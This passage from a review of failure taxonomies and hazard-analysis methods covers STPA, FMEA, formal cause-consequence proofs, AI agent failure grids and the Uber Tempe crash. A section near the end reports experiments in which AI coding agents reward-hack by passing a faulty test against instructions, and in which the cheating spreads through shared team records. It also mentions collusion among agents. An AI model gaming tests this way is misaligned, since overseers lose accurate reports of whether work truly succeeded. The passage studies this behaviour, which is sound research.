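Pandey and Singh tested the grid on five bugs, three from the public issue tracker of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, and two from their own stress tests. Five bugs are very little evidence for a claim about new bugs, and they fill only four of the ten cells. Every occupied row has entries in just one column, although Pandey and Singh write that no layer is exclusively loud or silent. They regard the empty row for model behaviour as a finding about how hard such failures are to document, but it also follows from their rule of admitting only bugs with a fully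 explained mechanism. By contrast, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) applies four categories to 156 serious incidents and reports a kappa of about 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement between annotators and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Even among the five bugs, one is hard to classify. When the gateway merges the arguments of several tool calls, it reports success, and the client saves the garbled text. On the next turn the client sends that text back and gets a decoding error. Pandey and Singh file the bug as silent, which is reasonable, but an engineer who first noticed it on the second turn might call it loud. They concede that their axes are not a provable or mutually exclusive division of all failures. Without mutually exclusive values, the crossing theorem can't guarantee that each failure belongs in exactly one cell.

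They rejected a third axis for severity as redundant, because in their view detectability almost entirely determines severity. Engineers fix obvious failures quickly, while silent ones persist. This is a good argument about how long a failure lasts, but a brief failure can still do great harm.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) records severity and detectability separately for 50 incidents, of which 36 are real and 14 are composites. None of the four real infrastructure failures was silent, yet the table lists 71% of infrastructure failures as critical or high in severity. All five evaluation failures, in which the testing or monitoring itself is broken, were silent, and 60% were critical or high. If detectability determined severity, one would expect the evaluation failures to have the higher percentage. The numbers are tiny, though, and the 71% must include composites, since it can't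 be a share of four incidents.

Bajaj also defines detectability relative to the monitors a team has installed. A failure can therefore move from silent to loud when somebody adds a check, even if the failure itself stays the same. Pandey and Singh found the overwritten conversations only because they happened to be measuring how consistent agents stayed over a long exchange.

### Thirty positions and 65 types

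Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, build a grid that crosses five stages of an agent's work with six capabilities. The stages run from the conditions the agent inherits from its model and training, through interpreting the goal, planning and execution, to composing the final answer. The capabilities are perception, learning, reasoning, actuation (such as running code or calling a tool), self-regulation, and interaction with people or other agents.

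The resulting grid has 30 cells, but Li and colleagues call them "localization cues" and warn against reading them as types of failure. When a tool call fails during execution, for example, the agent may have invented a wrong argument, or it may have sent a valid request to a service that was down. Both failures belong under execution and actuation, but the first calls for a change to the agent and the second for a change outside it. If the service returned a malformed reply and the agent did not check it, the service and the agent may both be at fault.

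A separate dictionary therefore records what happened, and a label records whether the source was the agent, something outside it, or both. The researchers drafted the dictionary from 397 failure records in the literature. They then applied it to 1,196 failures reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss bugs, and added a type when several reports showed a mechanism that the draft lacked. The final version has 65 types in 16 families. Searching a second source helped, because badly formatted input accounts for 65 of the GitHub failures and none of those from the literature.

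The dictionary matters more because the failures are unevenly spread over the grid. Of the 1,586 records with a complete position, 827 fall under execution and actuation. An engineer who knows only that a failure belongs there has learned little about it. Among the GitHub failures in that cell, 61% came from outside the agent and 39% from the agent itself.

In a check by a second annotator, kappa for the GitHub sample was 0.69 for stage, 0.67 for capability and 0.65 for type. For the literature sample it was 0.61, 0.63 and 0.72. In that sample the annotators agreed more on the collected types than on the derived positions, although one might expect a position to be easier to agree on than one of 65 types.

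Li and colleagues also froze the scheme and tried it on 69 failures from 12 later studies. All but one fitted an existing type, and the exception, called "context collapse", needed no new stage or capability. This is a better test of coverage than trying five bugs, but the dictionary includes general labels for failures with a clear source but an unknown mechanism, so a failure can fit even if nobody knows what went wrong. One of these residual categories holds 77 of the GitHub failures.

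### One retry storm in both grids

For the synchronised retries in the first grid, Pandey and Singh ran 100 agents at once against a simulated provider. When the provider returned a temporary error, every agent waited the same fixed interval, such as one second, and tried again. Each wave of requests exceeded the provider's limit, so most failed and the agents retried together again. This turned a brief fault into a lasting one. At a real provider, the agents could also run up charges for partial answers that nobody used.

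Pandey and Singh place the storm under governance and cost, the layer that contains retry policies. They call it loud because the errors are visible.

Under the rules of Li and colleagues, an analyst would separate two faults. The provider's temporary error is an external failure under execution and actuation. The retries belong under execution and self-regulation, because the rules assign repeated failed retries to self-regulation. The source is probably the agent, since better retry logic would have avoided the problem, but an analyst who gave more weight to the provider's error could choose "mixed".

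The stage is harder to assign. Li and colleagues tell annotators to prefer the stage at which a defect was introduced, if there is evidence of it. A programmer chose the fixed interval before any agent started work, and none of the five stages covers writing the agent's software. The analyst therefore has to use execution, the stage at which the defect first became visible.

Pandey and Singh recommend adding random delays, so that agents don't retry together, and a circuit breaker in the gateway that stops sending requests to a struggling provider. The label "execution and self-regulation" suggests the first repair, while "governance and cost" could suggest either. Neither label indicates that the retries did so much damage because a hundred agents made them at the same moment.

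### AdaMAST: fixed axes and a new list for each system

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, present AdaMAST, a method that produces a different failure list for each agent system. Language models read traces, which are records of the system's runs, and write named entries with definitions and evidence. People fix only three axes, according to where a repair would be made:

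| Axis | Repair | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | Change the software that coordinates the agents | Final answers break the required format |
| Role | Change what one agent does | A coordinator combines conflicting answers |
| Domain | Supply knowledge about the task | A calculation violates a physical law |

Cemri and colleagues say they "induce" these lists and avoid the word "infer" because it would suggest there is a hidden true taxonomy to recover, and they think there is none. If they are right, there is no master list against which to measure completeness.

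The failure lists for six domains had an average overlap of 0.14, on a scale from 0 (no shared entries) to 1 (identical lists). Some of the difference may come from wording and level of detail, since the overlap rose to 0.50 when the entries were translated into a fixed set of broad failures. The result supports making local lists, but it can't show whether a true taxonomy exists.

Before using a list, Cemri and colleagues require four language models to apply it consistently to new traces, with an average kappa of at least 0.75. If agreement is lower, the method merges, adds or relabels entries and tries again. They point out that this test shows consistency, not correctness, so they also compared the models' labels with those of four human experts on 117 traces. Agreement on the broad area of failure was 0.682 with the induced list and 0.516 with the 20 handmade categories that came with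 the traces.

The researchers then used the lists to improve agents. The main alternative was MAST, a fixed list of 14 failure modes that some of the same researchers had collected from multi-agent systems.

| Task | No failure list | MAST | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign a system that solves Olympiad problems (655 test problems) | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Repair software with SWE-agent (50 tasks) | 60% | 68% | 70% |
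| Repair software with Claude Code (150 sessions) | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Pick the best of five attempts by terminus-2 (89 tasks) | 71.2% | 68.5% | 73.0% |

In the first two rows, the systems without a list received free-text criticism. Claude Code received no added feedback, and the last row used a general-purpose judge. AdaMAST also beat free-text criticism on the other four redesign benchmarks, by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Its advantage over MAST is less certain because it amounts to one task out of 50 with SWE-agent, and the Olympiad result comes from a single run.

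### Places from a model, contents from observation

These designs suggest that designers can derive a short list of places where a system might fail, because they know its layers or stages in advance. They can't derive everything that might happen in each place, so they rely on observation. In Zendel and colleagues' vision checklist, too, new hazards were still turning up long after the grid of prompts was complete.

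Other researchers have combined the two in either order. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) starts with three places (reasoning, control flow and action) and fills them with failures from observed runs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) starts with more than sixty categories from 27 papers and merges them into six clusters matched to stages of an agent's work, although one cluster concerns whether the measurements are valid, which is not really a stage of that work.

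"Place" also has several meanings. For Pandey and Singh it is the layer where a failure begins, in *Diagnosing with Insights* it is the part of the run where the failure appears, and for Cemri and colleagues it is where the failure is repaired. These can easily differ. In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 32% of the 307 failures they studied began at a different step from the one where they appeared.

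Finding the step where a failure began may require an experiment. Ma and colleagues replaced the output of a suspect step with a corrected one, reran the rest of the workflow, and looked for the earliest correction that made the workflow succeed. This raised the accuracy of automatic diagnosis from 46.3% to 65.8%. Even with a complete list of steps, about a third of the failures would still have been assigned to the wrong step.

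Comparing collections provides the best evidence that a derived frame helps with coverage. In Li and colleagues' data, execution and actuation account for 64.8% of the positioned failures from GitHub but only 14.1% of those from the literature. Someone who had collected failures only from papers could use this difference to decide where to search next. Li and colleagues also judged that MAST could not express 39 of 50 sampled GitHub failures, but that result reflects the breadth of their 65 types, not the 30 positions.

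Evidence about diagnosis is weaker. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model judges organised around an agent's goals, plans and actions. On one benchmark, the judges identified 95% of the errors that people had marked and located 86% of them. They generally found more errors than judges with manually written prompts, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three-part frame and the other instructions. Li and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their labels help engineers more than symptoms alone do.

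Cemri and colleagues tested their axes directly by comparing the full taxonomy with a flat list of the same kind of entries. The axes added 3.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 1.7 on another, and neither difference was statistically conclusive. The first benchmark has 30 problems, so 3.3 points is about one problem. The taxonomies they report for these two benchmarks have no role entries, so the test probably involved only two of the three axes.

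How people or models use a list may matter more than how it is arranged. In another experiment, Cemri and colleagues asked language models to predict whether an agent's run had succeeded. On a set of mathematics problems, making the models check every entry on the list before answering lowered their accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. The models found real mistakes partway through runs that ended well, and wrongly predicted failure.

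## How far the guarantee depends on the system model

A derived list covers only what its system model can express, so two lists can both be complete and still contain different failures. Writing the model down at least lets a reader see what it includes. Thomas criticises fault tree analysis because it has no standard system model and no rule for when to stop looking for causes. Analysts usually work from a model in their heads, and without a stopping rule either, nobody can check that a tree is finished. One tree for an aircraft collision warning system includes an alert that never appears and an alert that the air traffic controller mistakes for a false alarm, but omits an alert that appears but that the controller doesn't notice.

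### What each model fixes

Seven of the methods covered so far make these choices:

| Method | Inside the boundary | Parts or stages | Properties or questions | Standard for counting a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 taxonomy of computer faults | Whatever system the analyst names | Development and use, hardware and software | Eight two-way viewpoints | What people intend the system to do |
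| CV-HAZOP | A picture's path from light source to output | Seven locations | 17 guide words | The information that the task needs |
| STRIDE-AI | The lifecycle of a learned component | Assets such as datasets | Six security properties | The properties that each asset needs |
| ML FMEA | The developers' pipeline | Eleven steps | Guide words | The value that each step should add |
| STPA | Control loops | Controllers and their commands | Four types of unsafe command | The analysts' list of hazards |
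| Error decomposition | One trained model and its population of cases | Three sources of excess error | None | A chosen loss |
| TASRA | Society | The creators of a technology | Five yes-or-no questions | Harm on a societal scale |

The last column probably matters most, because it determines what counts as a failure before any sorting begins. When the pedestrian detector trained on daytime photographs misses someone at night, the miss is a failure under the 2004 taxonomy, because the detector is meant to find pedestrians. In an STPA, the miss matters only if it can lead to a listed hazard, so missing a person standing safely on the far pavement might not count. In the error decomposition, the miss isn't counted if the analyst calculates error over daytime pictures alone.

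### Three ways to change the list

Suppose a car park bills drivers with a camera and a learned component that reads number plates. An analyst crosses these two parts with three kinds of failure (no output, wrong output and late output), then changes the model three times:

| Model | Calculation | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and plate reader | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Add a dimension: deliberate or accidental | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
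| Split the plate reader into a plate finder and a letter reader | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| Widen the boundary to include the payments database | 4 × 3 × 2 | 24 |

The new dimension doubles the number of cells without covering any new failures. A muddy lens and one that a vandal has painted over used to share a cell and now have separate ones. Splitting the plate reader adds six cells, which mostly sort the old failures more finely but also cover a few that the first model couldn't represent, such as a badly cropped plate that the letter reader still gets right.

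Widening the system boundary changes more. If the database wrongly lists a driver as unpaid, the camera and the plate reader have both worked correctly, and in the first three models the mistake counts as a condition in the outside world. In the fourth model it counts as an internal failure and has its own cell in the grid. The driver gets the same fine whichever model is used. Each grid is complete for its own model, so completeness gives the analyst no reason to choose the fourth.

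### Proving that no combination is missing

The strongest guarantee comes from formal proof. A model checker is a program that examines every state a formal model of a system can reach. Ortmeier, Reif and Schellhorn (2005), in *Deductive Cause-Consequence Analysis (DCCA)*, used one to find which combinations of component failures can lead to an accident.

Let Δ be all the failure modes in the model, and let Γ be some of them. The set Γ is critical for a hazard *H* if

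SYS ⊨ E(λ until *H*)

where SYS is the model of the system and λ means that no failure mode outside Γ occurs. In words, the system has at least one possible history in which *H* happens and nothing outside Γ has gone wrong first. A critical set is minimal if no smaller part of it is critical.

If the empty set is critical, the hazard can happen with every component working, so the design itself is wrong. Critical sets with one member correspond to the rows of an FMEA, and larger ones to the combinations in a fault tree. Once analysts have found every minimal critical set, a theorem guarantees that preventing one failure mode in each set prevents the hazard. If the hazard still happened, the failures before it would form a critical set. That set would contain a minimal critical set whose members had all occurred, which contradicts one of them having been prevented.

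Ortmeier and colleagues tried the method on the Elbe tunnel in Hamburg, where overhigh trucks may use only the newest of four tubes. Light barriers detect overhigh trucks, and overhead detectors show which lane a high vehicle is in. The system closes the entrance if a truck heads for the wrong tube. Timers switch the detection off after 30 minutes to reduce false alarms. The researchers began with twelve failure modes.

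They first found that the empty set of failure modes was critical, meaning that an accident could happen although no component had failed. Two overhigh trucks could pass the first light barrier side by side and then travel at very different speeds, and one could hit the tunnel. The researchers added simultaneous passing as a thirteenth failure mode, because traffic rules require such trucks to keep right. They could then prove the design correct. Their results still included the problem, but as misconduct by drivers instead of an error in the design.

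Thirteen failure modes have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations. Adding failures to a critical set, meaning one that can cause a collision, always leaves it critical, so most combinations need no separate proof. Five of the failure modes could each cause a collision alone, so all 7,936 combinations that include any of them are critical. One more proof showed that the other eight can't cause a collision even together, so the remaining 256 combinations are not critical. The analysis needed 18 proofs, which the model checker finished in a few minutes. In *Using Deductive Cause-Consequence Analysis (DCCA) with SCADE*, Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif applied the method in a widely used industrial tool for safety-critical software.

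The result covers every combination of the thirteen failure modes, but no failure mode outside that list. Ortmeier and colleagues state that "failure modes are assumed to be known", and suggest identifying them with a HAZOP or a similar method. They don't see this as a restriction in practice, since engineers have to build each failure mode into the model anyway. Their reasoning explains why the proof needs a list, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

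The tunnel example shows how much judgement goes into a system model. A traffic jam can delay a truck until a timer runs out, and the researchers treat the jam as a failure mode even though it comes from the environment. They allow for overhead detectors missing a vehicle but assume that light barriers never do, perhaps because a dead lamp looks the same as a truck blocking the beam. If a light barrier did miss a truck, the truck might reach the wrong tube without any of the thirteen failures having occurred, although the proof would still be correct.

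### The chance that the assumptions hold

David Powell proposed a measure for this problem in 1992, called assumption coverage. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restated it as a formula, which in simpler notation is:

Pr(*C*) = Pr(*C* | *X*) × Pr(*X*) + ε

Here *C* is the property that engineers want, such as "no collision", and *X* is the set of assumptions behind their proof. Pr(*X*) is the assumption coverage. When *X* concerns how components fail, this is the probability that a failing component fails in one of the assumed ways. The last term, ε, is the chance that *C* holds even though *X* is false, which a cautious engineer would count as zero.

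A perfect proof makes Pr(*C* | *X*) equal to 1, so the system's dependability is limited by the probability that its assumptions hold. Suppose the tunnel's operators prevent all five critical failures, and the model covers everything that happens at the entrance in 99 years out of 100. The proof then supports a 99% chance of a year without a collision, and checking more combinations inside the model can't raise that figure.

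Powell's own example is a computer built from several identical units, each of which fails on average once in five years. The design assumes that a failing unit crashes, meaning that it simply stops, and that at least one unit survives a ten-hour mission. These values give roughly the following numbers of system failures per million missions:

| Design | If every unit failure is a crash | If 99% of unit failures are crashes |
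|---|---|---|
| One unit | 228 | 228 |
| Two units | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| Three units | 0.00001 | 6.8 |

The third unit makes the system thousands of times safer if coverage is perfect. At 99% coverage it makes the system less safe, because it is one more unit that might send out wrong answers instead of stopping.

Engineers can avoid the problem by assuming nothing about how a unit fails. That assumption always holds, but the design needs four units instead of two to tolerate one failure. The four-unit design fails about 0.3 times per million missions, however the units behave. In general, a less restrictive assumption is at least as likely to be true but harder to build on. The value "other" in a taxonomy involves a similar tradeoff.

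The crash assumption is a poor fit for learned components. A detector that misses a pedestrian usually returns an answer on time, and nothing in the answer marks it as wrong. Powell's calculation also treats unit failures as independent, but three copies of a detector trained on the same daytime photographs would all miss the same person.

### Independent teams, one system

Nobody can measure the coverage of a failure list directly, because that would take a list of everything it omits. Comparing lists from independent teams gives a rough idea of coverage.

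*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) followed up two hospital teams that had separately carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a clinic service for patients taking a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other used SWIFT, a quicker method based on "what if" questions. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard lists of two companies competing for the same British military contract, halfway through the assessment and at the end.

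| Comparison | First list | Second list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hospital teams, same method | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Potts and colleagues, two methods | 61 | 72 | 16 or 17, plus partial matches |
| Caseley and colleagues, halfway | 46 | 40 | 22 |
| Caseley and colleagues, at the end | 40 | 41 | 35 |

The hospital teams largely agreed on the model. Both divided the work into the same main steps, and a researcher who watched staff on the wards recorded the same ones. Yet most of the failures on each team's list were missing from the other's. Shebl and colleagues then checked the lists against 22 incidents in the hospitals' records, and 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident. A HAZOP team would have found that failure quickly by applying the guide word "no" to the step of giving the drug.

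Potts and colleagues gave both groups the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. Because the groups differed in their members, methods and time (six hours for FMEA and two for SWIFT), the study can't show which difference mattered. The researchers estimated from the overlap between the groups' findings that about 190 risks might exist, many more than the two groups had found together.

Even that estimate leaves out risks that neither group could have found with the shared diagram, which covered only the clinic's own service. Earlier investigations had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, and both lists largely omitted them. The FMEA group raised the problem of patients not understanding their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

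The companies agreed much more closely by the end. Some of their early disagreement came from different designs and from optional features that the customer later dropped. Their lists also named broad hazards, which are easier to agree on than causes. Caseley and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP analysts achieved full reliability for hazards in only one of three studies. Reliability fell as low as 50% when the comparison included deviations and other contributing factors.

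Experience with a process doesn't remove the differences either. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019) compares HAZOPs of two industrial processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to be recognised at only one site as at all of them.

These counts depend on someone deciding when two entries mean the same thing. The two researchers who matched the clinic's risks agreed only moderately at first (kappa 0.48) and added a category for partial matches. Some experiments avoid the problem by not measuring overlap. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems. STPA produced 44% of the reported safety requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. These shares total 100%, so they don't show how many requirements the methods had in common. STPA also covered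 70% of the types of requirement, FMEA 60% and fault trees 30%, so even the best method missed some types that another one found.

### One rule, five control structures

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with language models that separates the rule from the system model more clearly. It describes its STPA tool as having "completeness by construction". A language model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure in its own way. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the language model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

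Five models released in 2024 or 2025 analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, using the same descriptions and the same rule. The lowest average was 45 unsafe control actions per system, and the highest was 183. Repeating the analysis with different random seeds changed the counts of four of the models fairly little, so chance explains only a small part of the gap. Some of the gap may come from how readily a model marks a slot as inapplicable, but a model that draws fewer controllers and commands also has fewer slots to fill.

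People seem to have the same difficulty. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) observes that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective, which significantly affects the outcome of an STPA. It offers a fixed series of steps for drawing the structure, which may make results more repeatable. But analysts who follow the same steps may also leave out the same things, as the two groups at the clinic did.

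### Learned components

None of these comparisons tested how well human teams agree about the failures of a learned component. Agreement might well be lower, because the hospital teams at least recognised the same steps, whereas STRIDE-AI, HILLS and the ML FMEA differ on whether labelling or training needs its own entry. In the nearest study, which concerns recruitment procedures at two organisations, *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) reports that the range of hazards a team can identify depends on its expertise, for example in bias or recruitment practice. It recommends using fairness taxonomies as prompts rather than as exhaustive catalogues, and leaves open how many analysts are enough.

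Formal proof carries over better if engineers treat the learned component as a single part. In the Elbe tunnel model, each overhead detector can miss a vehicle or report one that isn't there, and at two of the three detectors the system can also mistake a high vehicle for an overhigh one. A neural network with the same failure modes could replace a detector. The model checker would then find every combination in which a miss leads to a collision, whatever caused the miss. Engineers couldn't use it to decide whether to collect night photographs or correct the labels, because the tunnel model doesn't include training data.

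## Failures that fall between or outside the cells

A grid that is complete for its system model can still miss an accident in two ways. A failure falls between the cells if it results only from several of them at once or from an interaction between parts. A failure falls outside the cells if the system model can't express it, as mislabelled photographs fall outside a tunnel model that leaves out training data. Analysts can look for missing combinations among the existing entries, but they have to change the model to find failures outside it.

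### Why single cells miss combinations

The small grid in the first section has a cell for a disk fault that destroys the only saved copy of a model, and another for a failure of the server that stores the training data. An analyst who rates one cell at a time could reasonably call each failure tolerable, because the team can retrain a lost model from the data and still has the model if it loses the data. A team that loses both has to start the project again.

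The grid's 27 cells form 351 pairs, 2,925 triples, and more than 134 million combinations of two or more cells in all. The completeness theorem still holds, because each failure in a combination has its own cell, but it doesn't cover how the failures interact. FMEA has the same weakness. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that even mature applications of FMEA often miss unexpected interactions between components.

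Leaving out pairs of failures is sometimes harmless. The 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* gives the example of two amplifiers working side by side, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures the amplifier goes dead, which does no harm while the other one works. The handbook counts all other failures as critical, which gives the system a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing from a single amplifier failure. If the amplifiers fail independently, the chance that both go dead is less than 1 in a million, so ignoring it barely changes the estimate. But suppose an overheated cabinet that disables both amplifiers causes a tenth of the cases in which an amplifier goes dead. The chance that both go dead is then about 9 in 100,000, more than a hundred times higher.

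The four hazard contribution modes also leave out interactions. Smith and colleagues concede that a component's contribution often depends on other components, but they put the analysis of those interactions outside the scope of their paper. Their definition of unexpected performance, however, includes the effects of unanticipated interactions between features. An analyst can therefore label such a failure after finding it, but the modes include no procedure for finding it.

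### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash that illustrated the guide word "intermittent" happened on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

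The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object and predicted the object's path from that label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It also assumed that any object labelled "other" was stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
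|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

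The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, so that a false alarm would not cause a violent manoeuvre and the human operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. After the second ended, the car could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gently.

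The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Two other safeguards were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash.

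The car would probably have hit her even without the one-second wait. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking within the software's limits as soon as it detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 30. To avoid hitting her, the software had to detect the danger earlier, but the changing labels and discarded positions prevented this.

Suppose a safety team had analysed this car one row at a time. The relevant rows might have looked like this:

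| What happens | Effect if everything else works | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The software mislabels an object | It briefly predicts the wrong path | It uses the object's earlier positions |
| The software discards earlier positions | It has to rely on the label | The car brakes in an emergency |
| The car delays hard braking | It loses a second | The operator takes over |
| The operator looks away | Nobody supervises the software | The software usually drives safely |

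Every row has a safeguard, but each safeguard fails in one of the other rows. The worksheet would have recorded the wrong labels and the distracted operator. A careful analyst might also have traced a wrong label to the second row, because the software always discarded the positions when the label changed. But the format would not have led the team to consider all four rows together. The second and third rows might have been missing, since they describe what Uber designed the car to do. The car reported no sensor or system failures on the trip.

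Multiplying the probabilities of the rows wouldn't solve the problem either, because the operator's attention depended partly on the software. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it rarely fails. This operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Suppose the software misjudges one crossing pedestrian in 10,000. If operators looked away 1% of the time, both safeguards would fail together once in a million crossings. If they looked away 34% of the time, both would fail about once in 29,000.

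The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Such a statement can rank the conditions, but a safety team needs to know which combinations of them were dangerous.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Interactions can also matter when all the parts are copies of one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated by passing the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one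 input.

In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Some worked alone, and others could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission marked as accepted or rejected.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
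| A teammate's cheat, after review by another AI agent | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row had rejected 171 of 172 cheats. A third of the agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours and nobody's work was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Once the cheating had spread, agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours, and the teams in the table were not randomly assigned a cheat in their record, so other differences could explain part of these gaps. In an experiment where Vaid controlled the record, one accepted cheat raised the share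 that cheated by 41 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. When the networks moved to a second problem, no agent cheated, so the effect also seems to depend on the task. It depends on the model too, since agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they saw an accepted cheat.

An analyst could put every one of these cheats in a single-agent grid's cell for cheating on a test. But the grid doesn't represent what neighbouring agents did, so it can't show that one cheat led to another. An estimate of the frequency of cheating based on agents working alone would be 7%, far too low for a team with one accepted cheat in its record. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes interactions that change how often a known failure happens from those that create a new kind of failure. The copied cheats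 are a known kind of failure, while collusion is a new kind because it takes at least two agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes collusion among the risks that tests of single agents can't predict.

It is also easy to see an interaction where there is none. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and warn against treating a multi-agent setting as proof of a multi-agent effect. In the first round of one of Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone, although the teams' shared record was still empty. The early cheating was caused by an extra sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and only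 4 of 68 agents in teams did so once it was removed. A grid for one agent could therefore have covered this failure under misleading instructions.

### What the system model cannot express

Combining cells won't capture a failure that the system model can't represent. Such a failure can occur when the objective is wrong, when the parts do harm while meeting their specifications, or when the harm falls on people outside the system's boundary.

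Vaid's faulty test is an example of a wrong objective. The automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. In a grid that defines failure as not passing them, an honest agent's correct program counts as a failure, and a program that passes by cheating has no cell. Splitting the agent into more components or stages wouldn't change this, because every new cell would use the same definition. The analyst needs another standard, such as hidden tests or the judgment of someone who knows what the program is for.

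Harm can occur without a broken part. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an example involving an Airbus A320. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to help an aircraft stop on the runway, and would be dangerous in the air. The software therefore kept them closed until it had evidence of a landing, including a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. In one unusual landing, the aircraft touched down but did not meet the conditions in time, and the software prevented the pilots from overriding it. The reversers opened nine seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire. A list of departures from specification cannot include this accident, because the software followed its rule. STPA can describe it as a command that the controller did not provide in time.

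Uber's accident records suggest how the boundary of an analysis can exclude people who are harmed. Between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash, the company's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report whether unexpected braking contributed to any of these. In principle it easily could have, since a car that stops hard for an obstacle that isn't there may protect its own passengers and injure the driver behind. An analysis that covers only the test car and the people inside it would omit that driver's injury.

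A narrow boundary also makes a system look safer than it is. In an example from the *Fault Tree Handbook*, engineers duplicate the parts inside the boundary, which reduces the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. But the chance of failure from events just outside the boundary is still 1 in 10,000. The real risk is therefore about a hundred times higher than the engineers' figure, and further work inside the boundary would hardly reduce it.

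### Remedies and their costs

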